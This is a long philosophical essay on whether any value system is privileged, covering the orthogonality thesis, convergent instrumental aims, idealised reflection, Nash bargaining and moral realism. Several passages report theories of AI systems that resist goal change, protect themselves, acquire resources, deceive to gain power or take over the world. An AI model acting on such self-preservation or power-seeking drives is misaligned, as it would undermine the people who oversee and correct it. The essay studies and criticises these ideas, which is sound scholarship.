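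The test can also favour a goal over its opposite for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Computers can quickly find the shortest route between two towns in a large road network, but nobody knows a quick way to find the longest route that never passes through the same town twice. That doesn't make short journeys better than long ones. Similarly, destroying things is usually easier than creating them, so an optimiser could probably carry out "let nothing be alive" more easily than "let everyone live well".

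Someone might treat the test as one of several standards that the best value system must meet. The goals of making paperclips and killing everyone would still pass it, and most human moralities would still fail. But failing isn't always a fault. A rule against cruelty clearly forbids torture despite its vague edges, and its vagueness lets people apply it to forms of cruelty that nobody had thought of when it was adopted. A precise list of forbidden acts would give definite but often wrong answers about these new cases.

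Whether someone has a reason to make her values more precise depends on what she wants to do with them. If she plans to hand her affairs over to a powerful machine, she should spell out her wishes, as she should in a will. She has much less need to if she plans to keep making her own decisions. But the infinite gambles are a problem even for someone who makes her own decisions. If she wants to save as many lives as possible, she can't use expected value to choose between two St Petersburg games. Her own values give her a reason to find another way of choosing, though, as with the donor's cycle, those values may not determine which.

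### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The paperclip goal might not be implementable after all, because a machine clever enough to take over the world might be too clever to go on wanting paperclips. This would contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here is roughly skill at achieving goals. The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind can't represent a very complicated goal, and an agent whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

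In its weak form, the thesis is only that such agents are possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, has defended a stronger version, that pursuing a goal is no harder for an intelligent agent than working out how to achieve it. If aliens offered to cure a disease for every million paperclips, clever people could work out how to make a great many of them. On the strong version, a machine with paperclips as its final goal could do the same reasoning, and wanting them for their own sake wouldn't make it any less clever.

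Armstrong defends the weak version by arguing that anyone who denies it has to believe there is some goal that no highly capable machine could have, even if a whole society with enormous resources tried to build one that did. This is hard to accept, because engineers could start with a machine that just answers questions well, ask it repeatedly what would produce the most paperclips, and connect it to robots that carried out its answers. The whole system would then behave as if it wanted paperclips.

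In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that people use "intelligence" in two senses. Someone who predicts that machines will outdo humans at everything must mean general intelligence, which includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. On this view, a machine that could never ask whether paperclips matter would lack an ability that humans have, so it wouldn't be generally intelligent.

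The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon in a paper of the same year. He argues that a machine might be able to question its goal and still keep it. It might read all of moral philosophy and understand every argument, but it would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result. Müller and Cannon could object that this isn't really reflecting on a goal. If they are right, there are standards for final goals that don't come from the goals an agent already has. But someone who believes in a privileged frame has to show that such standards exist, and so can't assume it as a premise here.

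The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a more detailed case that a superintelligent machine might become ethical without anyone making it so. He begins with the difficulty of writing goals down. If we show a machine a paperclip and tell it to make more things like that, we haven't told it in what respects they should be alike, such as whether the dust on the paperclip matters. A machine with complex goals would therefore have to learn them by reasoning about what its final goals are. Petersen thinks it would try to make them fit together with the goals of its past and future selves. But a machine that can copy itself or gradually turn into something else would see that there is no sharp line between its future self and other agents, so it might try to make its goals fit with everyone else's too.

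Petersen's argument gives a superintelligence a motive that it could easily lack. A machine could care most about the agents who most resembled it, even if no sharp line separated them from other agents, just as noon differs from midnight although there is no sharp line between day and night. Smith faced the same difficulty when he tried to derive concern for other people from concern for one's future self. Armstrong's point about learning raises another problem, because the goals a machine has while it is learning would give it a reason to influence what it learns. A machine also would not need to learn a goal simple enough to write down exactly, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

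In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor defends a position between strong orthogonality and the view that all sufficiently intelligent agents would end up with the same goals. Her main argument is that agents don't neatly divide into beliefs and values that could vary separately. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it replaces the concepts it used to describe its goals, as with the missionary who stopped believing in souls. It may also notice that two things it treated differently are alike in every way that matters to it.

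This is probably the most plausible of the objections. It suggests that very intelligent agents are unlikely to have goals that rest on confusions, but that gives little reason to hope that intelligence leads to goodness, because malevolent goals needn't rest on confusions. A malevolent ruler could understand illness better than his subjects' doctors do and still want his subjects to be ill.

An agent could also have a reason to change its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. If other agents could partly see its utility function and responded to what they saw, it might change that function to bargain, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail more effectively. Parfit's man in the desert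 would have got home if he could have made himself want to keep his promise. The changes would depend on how other agents behaved. A machine might become more honest to find partners, or more vengeful to frighten its enemies. The changes would also depend on how intelligent the machine was, so its intelligence would influence its goals. The January 2020 preprint left "strong" out of its title, and adding it was sensible because the argument doesn't rule out any combination of goal and intelligence.

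More recent critics appeal to competition. Even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, some may spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that rivalry between companies and between armed forces will favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. A similar argument might seem to rule out paperclips as a goal. Suppose one machine reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year, while another spends a tenth of its resources on paperclips each year and so grows only 1.8-fold. If they start equal, the first will have about 194 times as much as the second after fifty years.

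But a patient paperclip machine could grow as fast as its rival by reinvesting everything for fifty years and making its paperclips afterwards. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, made this kind of point in 2012 about competition to settle space. Such competition mainly favours patience. It puts agents at a disadvantage if they have goals they can't postpone, such as never deceiving or killing anyone along the way, so it might well eliminate scruples while the goal of making paperclips survives. That would be no more evidence against the scruples than the invasion of the Chatham Islands was against the Moriori law.

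### Aims that nearly every agent would find useful

Intelligent agents may not all share a final goal, but they might still want many of the same things as means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers take steps to prevent it.

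Richard Hollerith, commenting on Yudkowsky's posts as Richard_Hollerith2, compares an agent that wants there to be as many new experiences as possible with one that wants there to be as many gold atoms as possible. Their first moves would be much the same. They would secure a supply of electricity and learn to rewrite their own source code. They would look for other powerful agents, find out what those agents wanted, and negotiate where a fight would leave both sides worse off. They would also check their beliefs about the world, for instance by finding out whether the laws of physics are the same ten billion light years away.

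In 2008 a blogger called Roko proposed that people should adopt such aims as their final values. He called them universal instrumental values and thought they had a better claim to be objective than ordinary human values, because a very wide range of agents would pursue them whatever else they wanted. His list included self-preservation, acquisition, efficiency and creativity, which he thought embodied the best aspects of human civilisation. Hollerith had already adopted a similar view, goal system zero, which requires everyone to pursue the common instrumental values as ends in themselves.

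An agent that turns its means into ends can go on pursuing them after they stop being useful. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats means and ends as separate types, like data types that a program never converts into each other. In its example, a brother decides whether to give his sister penicillin, which would raise her chance of living from 30% to 90%. If her life is worth 1 and her death 0, giving it has an expected value of 0.9, and not giving it 0.3. These figures already include all of the penicillin's value, so if he also valued giving it at 0.5 for its own sake, he would count part of its benefit twice. He would also keep giving it to her after she had recovered, because that would be worth 1.5 to him and stopping only 1.

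Yudkowsky made a similar objection in his reply to Roko, posted on 22 August 2008. Driving a car is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties and many other things, and almost any intelligent agent would find travel useful. But somebody who made travel a final value would drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had listed creativity but not driving because humans admire creativity, not because Roko had followed a rule for deciding what belonged on the list.

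Yudkowsky also questioned whether Roko's values were more objective than others. There is nothing that all possible agents would do, because for any action we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to avoid it. We could instead ask what most possible agents would do, but the answer depends on how much weight each kind of agent gets. Fixing the weights gives the question a single correct answer, but defining health precisely does the same for the question of how much health there is in a region. A paperclip machine could know both answers and not care about either. *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, a later discussion page for the post, summarises the post as saying that anyone who considers changing their morals has to use the "meta-morals" they already have. Roko already thought that universality mattered, so for him it was a reason to change his values.

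Shulman raised a different objection on Roko's blog. Whether an agent wants more pleasure than suffering or the reverse, it wants power for agents who share its aim. It might prefer that everyone had less power if this served that aim better.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the point with two switches. Someone sets the first switch now, and someone else, or the same person, sets the second one later. The figures show how much happiness results:

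| | Second switch left alone | Second switch flipped |
|---|---|---|
| First switch left alone | +1 | −1 |
| First switch flipped | +3 | −3 |

Someone who wants happiness will leave the second switch alone, and someone who wants misery will flip it. Flipping the first switch makes the later choice matter three times as much. Both will therefore flip the first switch if they expect to control the second, and neither will if they expect the other to control it. They seem to agree if we ask only what agents want for their own future selves, but they disagree about who should have the power.

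Roko replied to Shulman that he meant only that the same things would be right for each agent considered in isolation. That is much weaker agreement than a shared morality needs. Two generals may both believe in holding the high ground, but that doesn't help them decide which of them should have it. Roko later accepted most of the criticism, including the point that finding universality compelling is itself a preference that people can reject.

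Hollerith didn't base his case on universality. He said that the usefulness of goal system zero was not a good reason to value it for its own sake. He mentioned common instrumental values mainly because they were the quickest way to explain it. When a commenter he addressed as Carl objected that nearly every agent would find it useful to avoid being converted to goal system zero, Hollerith replied that the same was true of almost every other goal system. That is a fair reply for Hollerith to make, but Roko couldn't have used it, because Roko's test of what is right was what nearly every agent finds useful.

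One reason Hollerith did give was simplicity. He thinks people should prefer simpler systems of values, other things being equal, as scientists prefer simpler theories. He also thinks that nothing counts as evidence for or against a value, so learning about the world gives people no reason to make their values more complicated. He accepts the startling consequence that devoting a billion galaxies to fun would waste them just as much as devoting them to experiments in pain, unless the fun happened to be more useful for something else.

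Hollerith's comparison with science leaves out why scientists value simplicity. A complicated theory can fit almost any observations, so its fit with past observations is weaker evidence that it will predict new ones. If nothing counts as evidence for or against a value, this reason for preferring simplicity doesn't apply to values. And if simplicity were enough, Hollerith should give up goal system zero for the goal of making as many gold atoms as possible, which is simpler still.

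## Would reflection or bargaining bring different value systems together?

People change their moral views when they learn new facts, hear better arguments or think for longer. If everyone did enough of this, they might all reach the same values. A frame that people reached from many different starting points would have a good claim to be privileged, since everyone would have started from her own frame. People who still disagreed could look for a compromise, and perhaps one compromise would be better than the rest.

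### What would people conclude if they thought for longer?

An idealisation is a procedure for working out what someone would value with more knowledge, time and reflection. The best-known account of moral reflection comes from John Rawls, who adapted Nelson Goodman's idea about rules of inference. Suppose a woman believes that doctors should do whatever saves the most lives, but also that a surgeon mustn't kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. She could drop the principle, change her mind about the surgeon or add an exception. She keeps adjusting her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together and she no longer wants to change any of them. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. She reaches it by keeping the beliefs she finds most credible after considering the alternatives, rather than by dropping beliefs at random until the rest are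 consistent.

On Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal-observer theory, an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake in the matter, is calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. If one ideal observer approved of an act and another didn't, the act would not be right. Richard Brandt objected that two people could know all the facts and still react differently because of how they grew up.

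In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that we have a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want us to do it in our circumstances. Fully rational people know the relevant facts and have desires that fit together well. Smith expected them to agree, partly because moral argument has already produced considerable agreement. Richard Joyce accepts much of this account but doubts that fully rational people would agree. Even they get their desires by correcting the ones they started with, and Joyce thinks people's starting desires are too different for this to bring them together. If he is right, Smith's account implies that we have no moral reasons.

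Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory is that what is right is what we would want if we knew more facts, could consider more arguments, and understood and controlled ourselves better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates the idea with someone who asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, reasoning that the other person would have asked for it if she had known there was no orange juice.

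Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that a superintelligent machine should act on whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes agree about. One motive is a worry about getting values permanently wrong. If the ancient Greeks had built such a machine, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to ask it what they would want if they knew more.

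On this theory, a pill that made you want to murder children wouldn't make it right to murder them, because what is right depends on extending the mind you have now, before taking it. But the theory needs a way to tell a good argument from something that merely changes people's minds, such as a pattern of spinning pixels that disrupts the brain. According to Arbital, the distinction rests on standards that we would endorse ourselves. This is sensible for people with clear standards, but many people have never thought about which influences they would accept.

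### Would every intelligent being agree?

Strong moral realism, which Roko once found somewhat credible, requires more agreement than any of these theories. Roko's *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* defines it as the view that, given enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world, all or almost all beings, whether human, alien or artificial, would agree on what physical state the universe ought to be in and would therefore help bring it about.

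The claim about helping is much stronger than the claim about agreeing. Someone can believe that she ought to give away half her income and not do it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could likewise understand morality and go on making paperclips. Yudkowsky accepts this. In the discussion under Roko's post, he considers aliens who eat their babies and says that they and humans aren't disagreeing about morality, because the aliens' word for what they ought to do means something else. The two species could agree about which acts are moral in the human sense and which fit the alien code, and still want different things. Another participant thought this invited a charge of chauvinism. However we describe the case, the humans and aliens wouldn't work together on one plan for the universe.

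Roko thinks most philosophers who call themselves realists don't believe a claim this strong, so rejecting it doesn't refute them. Rejecting it also leaves open whether humans would agree with one another. There is more hope of agreement among humans, because people have similar needs and almost everywhere value some kinds of cooperation.

### When the order of arguments matters

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug. It would give Ann, who has had a hard life, one more year of good health, or Ben, who has had an easy one, five more years. Carla hasn't yet formed a view about such choices. She thinks only that it is good to help people when doing so costs nobody anything. She is about to hear of two principles:

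- P: when we can't help everyone, we should do whatever brings the largest total benefit.
- Q: when we can't help everyone, we should help whoever is worst off.

Each fits Carla's starting view, but P favours Ben and Q favours Ann, so she can't hold both. Suppose she accepts every new principle that is consistent with what she already believes and rejects the rest. She then accepts whichever of P and Q she hears first and rejects the other. Her final values depend on the order, even though she hears both principles and makes no logical mistake. With ten unrelated pairs of principles like this, she could end up with any of 2^10, or 1,024, different moral views.

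Carla could avoid this by hearing both principles before accepting either. If P fits her other judgements better than Q does, she will choose P whichever she hears first. But if they fit equally well, she needs another way to choose. People also find it hard to consider everything at once. Someone who has lived by P for twenty years has probably made friends who share it, chosen a job that suits it and come to judge many cases by it, so by the time she hears about Q, P fits far better than it did at first.

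The moral views a person reaches through reflection may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik compares this to sledging on fresh snow, where the first tracks make it harder to go any other way. He asks whether we should expose a person to the same arguments in every possible order, which for twenty arguments would mean about 2.4 billion billion orders. We would also have to decide what to do if the results differed, and he thinks they almost inevitably would.

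He also suspects that people acquire moral views during a formative period, somewhat as they come to find certain features attractive. In his experience, it is almost impossible to change the moral views of anyone over about 25, and the core of his own was in place by 19. If he is right, more information won't make people's moral views converge, just as it wouldn't make everyone attracted to the same person. But these are impressions rather than data, and even people who rarely change their minds now might do so if they had a thousand years and no reputation to protect.

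### Which idealisation is the right one?

Even if the order of arguments made no difference, somebody would have to decide what counts as reflection. Reading philosophy presumably does and brain damage presumably doesn't, but Tomasik asks whether psychedelic mushrooms, moving music and powerful sermons do. He points out that for any moral view X, one possible way to idealise a person's values is "update to view X". If we appeal to the person's own views about which way is best, we could ask how to idealise those views, and so on without end.

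The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined three ways of choosing an idealisation, and he finds problems with all of them.

We could choose a procedure for reflection, such as giving the person all the facts, without consulting her attitudes. This works well for a man who takes his new puppy to the park because he wants it to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot. Once he knew, he would see that he wasn't getting what he wanted. It works less well for somebody whose desires conflict. If no fact she knows now can settle which desire matters more, it isn't clear why knowing all the other facts would settle it.

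Somebody who knew everything would also be very unlike us. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being could fill the world with happy puppies, but it prefers an intricate arrangement of light and tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. It may have discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about. He would agree with it if he went through the same changes, but that doesn't help him decide whether to trust them, because brainwashing can also produce agreement.

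If we instead use whichever idealisation the person favours now, she may be undecided about this too, or make a mistake. In Carlsmith's example, a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to her. She thinks of this as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read the novel she would think it had helped her see the truth. Her present standards might rule out reading it, but people who avoided reading anything that might change their minds would also keep many of their errors.

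The remaining possibility is to use the idealisation that she would favour once idealised. But we would first have to know which idealisation to apply, and people who have been through a process can too easily come to approve of it. Someone whom a clever persuader had made love paperclips would probably be grateful, and any frame can likewise be approved by its own standards.

Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. There are some things that hardly any plausible version of him would want, such as to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, just as some people are definitely bald even though the word "bald" has vague boundaries. He suggests that we think of our idealised selves as advisers. When a friend was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free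 to reject that self and its values.

His arguments show that we can't choose an idealisation without relying on some values, but they leave open whether different idealisations would produce very different views. Almost everyone who reflected for long enough, in any reasonable way, might arrive at much the same view. Nobody has tried this, so Tomasik's expectation that the results would differ is no better established than Smith's expectation that they would agree.

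### What would agreement prove?

Almost all humans like sweetness, and further reflection probably wouldn't change this. They like it because they have similar tongues and brains, not because sugar is good independently of anyone's taste. Cats can't taste sweetness at all. If people everywhere came to share a morality, similarities between humans might explain that too.

Lukas Gloor, a critic of moral realism, says he could be persuaded that a single view of how to do good for others is correct. He imagines philosophers with unlimited time, an excellent library, history's great moral thinkers brought back to life and a superintelligent assistant to answer their questions. If nearly all the philosophers reached the same precise view, he would count that as moral realism. But he grants that their agreement might only show that they started with the same attitudes, and that small changes in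 what counts as ideal conditions could change the result.

We could try to rule out shared attitudes by including beings with very different ones, but it is hard to decide which beings to include. Tomasik guesses that if we started with arbitrary minds, about as many would end up wanting to increase suffering as to reduce it. He guesses that most minds of the kinds evolution tends to produce would end up wanting to reduce it, since a norm against suffering should be common in many kinds of societies. The amount of agreement would therefore depend on the sample, and someone who wanted to increase suffering could reasonably object to the second sample.

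Agreement among humans would still matter a great deal to humans. If someone learned that everybody who started with her outlook had rejected it after hearing every argument she could think of, she would have good reason to doubt it. But she would have a reason to change it only if she trusted those people more than her present convictions.

### What philosophers believe now

Professional philosophers have spent more time reflecting on ethics than most people, but they still disagree. David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed them twice for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In the first survey, 56.3% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% anti-realism, according to a comment by Toby Ord in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. In the 2020 survey, the figures were about 62% and 26%.

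The same survey asked about normative theory, the part of ethics concerned with which acts are right. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. About 32% favoured deontology, which holds that some duties apply even when breaking them would have better results, and about 31% favoured consequentialism. Respondents could choose more than one.

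So if exactly one of the three theories is correct, most of the philosophers surveyed don't accept it. Many of them believe there are moral facts but disagree about what they are. The rise in support for realism isn't good evidence that opinion is converging, because the two surveys sampled different groups of philosophers.

Ord cited the earlier figures against people who gave moral realism almost no chance of being true, and the figures suggest that those people were overconfident. But the figures are weak evidence for or against convergence after ideal reflection. Philosophers have ordinary lifespans and careers to protect, and because they learn from one another, their agreements and disagreements aren't fully independent. The figures do count against the idea that a few decades of careful thought are enough for people to reach agreement.

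### Could better reasoners do better?

Perhaps AI systems could succeed where philosophers haven't. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided the systems reflect on morality and change their values in response. People would first need strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, were good at philosophy and had made sensible decisions when less was at stake.

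One argument for reflecting on our values appeals to history. Nearly every past society tortured people, fought unnecessary wars or oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid terrible moral mistakes. Many mistakes come from not thinking about a subject at all. Most people who ignore the suffering of wild animals, for example, have never considered arguments about it and rejected them.

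This is a good reason to expect reflection to help, even if there is no single correct way to reflect. Almost any reasonable idealisation would involve at least thinking about wild animals. It is harder to know whether the whole history of moral change has been progress, since we judge it by values it produced.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that what you would want after reflection gives you a reason now. For example, if your drink is poisoned and you would refuse it if you knew, you have a reason not to drink it. But in that case you already want to live, and learning about the poison only helps you do that. Carlsmith's altruist would want something different after reading the egoist novel, so the poison example doesn't show that she should take her future self's advice.

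A stronger argument for reflection is that values will probably drift over millions of years towards whatever spreads most easily, unless someone fixes them in place. Nobody would be glad to live under values that the ancient Egyptians had fixed for ever. Even imperfect reflection can be better than drift or permanently fixed values. This is a convincing reason to encourage reflection, even for people who doubt that it leads to a single answer, although someone with firm convictions might prefer to protect those.

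Gloor thinks that how much we should defer to later reflection depends on how settled our own views are. He compares trying to be good with trying to be fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter have different ideals of fitness, and neither has made a mistake. Someone who hasn't chosen a sport has little to lose by learning more before she decides. A committed marathon runner could lose something she cares about if she left the choice to a long process of reflection.

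Under the proposal, if there are no moral facts, the machines should act as a parliament of the theories that ideally reflective humans would hold. In the blogger's example, 50% of the seats go to people who want the greatest total wellbeing, 30% to people who deny that adding happy people makes the world better in itself, and 20% to people who think it does so only if the added lives are good enough. But to fill the seats we would need to know which idealisation to use, and a different one might produce different percentages. The parliament also needs voting rules, which turns a question about reflection into one about bargaining.

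### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two communities have to divide 100 units of empty land. Community A wants as many people as possible to live well, and every unit it gets will support the same number of people. Community B wants wild places to exist, but each additional unit matters less to it than the one before. If A gets x units and B gets the rest, the division is worth x to A and √(100 − x) to B. If they can't agree, neither gets any land.

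In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to settle such cases. For each possible agreement, we work out how much better off each side would be than if there were no agreement. We then multiply the two gains and choose the agreement with the largest product. Here that means making

x × √(100 − x)

as large as possible. The product stops rising when 2(100 − x) = x, so x = 200/3. A gets about 67 units and B gets about 33.

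A gets more because B is more afraid of ending up with nothing. B would be equally happy with 25 units for certain and a coin toss between 100 and none, since √25 is half of √100. A would want at least 50 units to give up the toss.

Nash's method has an advantage over averaging everyone's scores, because it doesn't require one point on A's scale to mean the same as one point on B's. If we multiplied all of B's figures by 1,000, every product would also be 1,000 times larger, so the same division would still win. Nash also proved that his is the only method that meets a short list of conditions, so anyone who accepts them all has to accept his answer. Two of the conditions are that the method never chooses a division if another would be better for both sides, and that it treats the two sides alike when their situations are alike.

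But not everyone does. One of Nash's conditions is that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't affect the result. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped this condition in 1975 and proposed that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Their method gives A about 62 units. Someone who thinks the two communities deserve equal shares would give each 50. Communities that couldn't agree about land might not agree about which method to use.

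The result also depends on what each side can do without an agreement. Suppose A could seize 40 units by force and leave B with nothing. A then gains only x − 40 from an agreement, so we maximise (x − 40) × √(100 − x). The maximum occurs when 2(100 − x) = x − 40, so x = 80.

| If they don't agree | A gets by agreement | B gets by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets any land | 67 | 33 |
| A seizes 40 units and B gets none | 80 | 20 |
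| B seizes 40 units and A gets none | 32 | 68 |

A's share ranges from 32 to 80, though neither side has changed its values or heard a new argument. B has good reason to accept 20 units if the alternative is none, but no reason to conclude that homes for people matter four times as much as wild places. If B later raises a larger army, it will have a reason to demand new terms.

Wild animals may already live on the land. They can't threaten anyone or offer anything in return, so how badly they fare doesn't change any of these calculations unless A or B happens to care about them. Tomasik raises this worry about compromise in general. He thinks a compromise that reflects everyone's power is usually the best result people can expect for their own goals. But it seems to him unfair to the weak and voiceless, including animals, and he doesn't want to start feeling that might makes right. He is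 right to separate what serves people's goals from what is fair, because people can keep to a bargain without believing that its terms are just.

We could ignore threats and ask what the communities would agree to if they had equal power, or if neither knew which side it was on. Constructivists often use imaginary agreements like these, and the result would probably be fairer to B. But people who think that conquest gives a right to land would see no reason to ignore A's army. We would also have to decide whether anyone should bargain on behalf of the animals.

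Bargaining works better when people care about different things. Bentham's Bulldog points out that ordinary morality is mostly about what happens on and around the Earth, whereas someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing cares much more about the rest of the universe, where nearly all the resources are. One side could have the solar system and the other everything beyond it, and both might get almost all of what they wanted. Such an agreement is better than conflict by both sides' standards, so it's an attractive goal, but it wouldn't help people who objected to what the others planned to do in distant galaxies.

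### Cooperating with people we will never meet

Some people think compromise should extend even to beings who can't communicate with one another. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as you do but have different values. Suppose you can produce either 5 units of what you value or 8 units of what a distant agent values, and that agent has the same choice in reverse. You can't affect what it does, but if it reasons as you do, your decision to help is evidence that it has decided to help too. If you both help, each gets 8 units of what it values instead of 5.

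One participant in an online discussion of this idea concluded that there is a single optimal compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from it misses out on gains from cooperation. If this is right, people should largely ignore their own values and act on an estimate of the values held throughout the universe.

The argument depends on treating your choice as a reason to expect benefits that it doesn't cause, which many decision theorists reject. Even if we accept this, the argument doesn't single out one compromise. In the example of the two communities, no division that uses all the land can be improved for one side without making things worse for the other. A gets 67 units under one such division and 5 under another. The communities can't choose between these divisions just by avoiding waste, and agents in different galaxies have the same problem.

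To choose, we would have to decide how much weight each agent gets. The same participant was inclined to give more weight to powerful agents, but acknowledged that a being that knew it was the most powerful would probably have little interest in cooperating. We also know almost nothing about what distant beings value. Another contributor suggested that nearly all of them would want others to ask before crossing their boundaries, such as skin, fences and borders. This is plausible for beings that have boundaries and want to keep them, but it leaves a lot undecided. For example, a rule against entering the communities' land without permission doesn't determine how the land should be divided.

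### Bostrom's hierarchy of norms

Nick Bostrom, who described the orthogonality thesis, thinks groups negotiate morality as they go along. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), he says that norms develop as people learn what will make others angry, and that powerful people have more influence over those norms. Because people sometimes condemn others by mistake, he defines a community's moral norms as the rules that would describe its members' praise and blame after a slight idealisation, such as correcting obvious factual errors. He keeps the idealisation slight because accusers act on their current views when they punish someone, even if a million years of thought might change those views.

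In one of his examples, one community believes that everybody should favour blue people and another believes that everybody should favour green people. If they rarely meet, each could treat the other's word for "ought" as having a different meaning. If they meet often, he thinks it more useful to say that they disagree, that whichever view would prevail after slight idealisation is correct, and that both are wrong if neither would prevail. He also recommends that they work out norms they can share.

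These communities can belong to larger ones. A family has norms, and so do the profession and the civilisation that its members belong to. Bostrom conjectures that at the top there may be a "cosmic host", made up of whatever beings have most influence over the universe. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines or gods. They would have had the time and intelligence for the reflection that humans can only imagine, so their norms could result from a much longer process of idealisation than ours.

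Such a hierarchy would give meaning to the dissident's claim that her society is wrong about its own fundamental standards. On Bostrom's account, she could be right because her neighbours would agree with her if they corrected a few simple errors. She could also be right because her view matched the norms of the cosmic host, even if her neighbours would never agree.

Bostrom compares people to a worker with a junior and a senior manager. She deals directly only with the junior manager, but she should still learn what the senior manager wants, because it will affect what the junior manager does. Similarly, people have a reason to care about the norms of a cosmic host that could affect them or something they care about. Bostrom guesses that these norms would favour cooperation, modesty and kindness, and suggests that rescuing a bumblebee from your house is a way of cooperating with "the great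 unknown".

He also asks whether his account leaves the weak at the mercy of the strong. He answers that powerful groups sometimes adopt norms that protect the weak, for example to win popular support against their rivals. People who care about the weak can use their influence to establish such norms, and the cosmic host might require them. These possibilities give reason for hope but don't guarantee that the weak will be protected. He adds that a future with some concern for the vulnerable seems much less bleak than one without it, and that even a small chance of cosmic cooperation justifies some effort.

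It is hard to see why the norms at the top of this hierarchy would be better than those below, rather than just harder to resist. The worker should pay attention to the senior manager because he can affect her life, and she would have the same reason to do so if he were a bully. If a cosmic host existed and enjoyed watching suffering, people might be wise to obey it, but they would have no more reason to admire its values than the Moriori had to admire those of their conquerors.

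## Could moral facts make one value system correct?

Moral realists can say that a cosmic host that enjoyed watching suffering would simply be wrong, however powerful it was. They can say the same of Caligula, even if his values are coherent and he would keep them after endless reflection.

### What people assume when they argue about morality

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, David Enoch tries to convince self-described relativists that they aren't relativists. He borrows a joke from Korsgaard about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach, for the child, is that he dislikes it. It isn't funny when a woman is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages because she would have believed that the Earth is the centre of the universe, which is false. It also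 isn't funny when a man is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century because he would have accepted slavery, which is wrong. The man seems to think of the wrongness of slavery much as the woman thinks of astronomy.

Enoch adds that arguing about abortion feels more like arguing about the causes of global warming than about whether milk chocolate is better than dark. He also asks whether moral facts depend on our opinions. Top hats would be fashionable if everyone wore them and thought they were cool. But smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless, and it seems just as clear to him that sex discrimination would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

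These tests concern what people mean by their moral claims, and Enoch accepts that they don't show that any of those claims are true. He thinks many people's religious claims would pass too. A devout Catholic may be glad she wasn't brought up in another faith even if atheism is correct. A Greek and a Callatian could each be glad not to have grown up among the other's people.

Enoch has another argument, about how people settle conflicts, which Andrew Sepielli illustrates with two cases in his review of Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). If you and I want to eat at different restaurants, we can fairly toss a coin. If we find a stray dog, and you want to torture it while I want to look for its owner, I shouldn't toss a coin. Enoch concludes that moral conflicts aren't just conflicts of preference, because if they were, compromise would be appropriate in both cases.

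Sepielli replies that the dog has interests too, so an impartial person would side with the dog. He also mentions a simpler reply, that a subjectivist might want to compromise about restaurants but not about cruelty. This won't satisfy believers in objective morality, but it does explain why the subjectivist refuses to toss the coin.

### Do people need moral facts to make decisions?

Enoch's argument from deliberation is more ambitious, because it is meant to show that there really are objective truths about what people have reason to do:

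1. When people deliberate, they try to find the right answer to the question of what to do. This commits them to believing that there are truths about reasons that don't depend on what they think or want.
2. Deliberating isn't optional for beings like us.
3. If a project isn't optional, and we can't carry it out without a certain belief, we are justified in holding that belief.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are objective truths about reasons.

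Step 3 looks like wishful thinking. A castaway may be unable to go on gathering food unless she believes that a ship is coming, but her need for the belief isn't evidence that one is coming.

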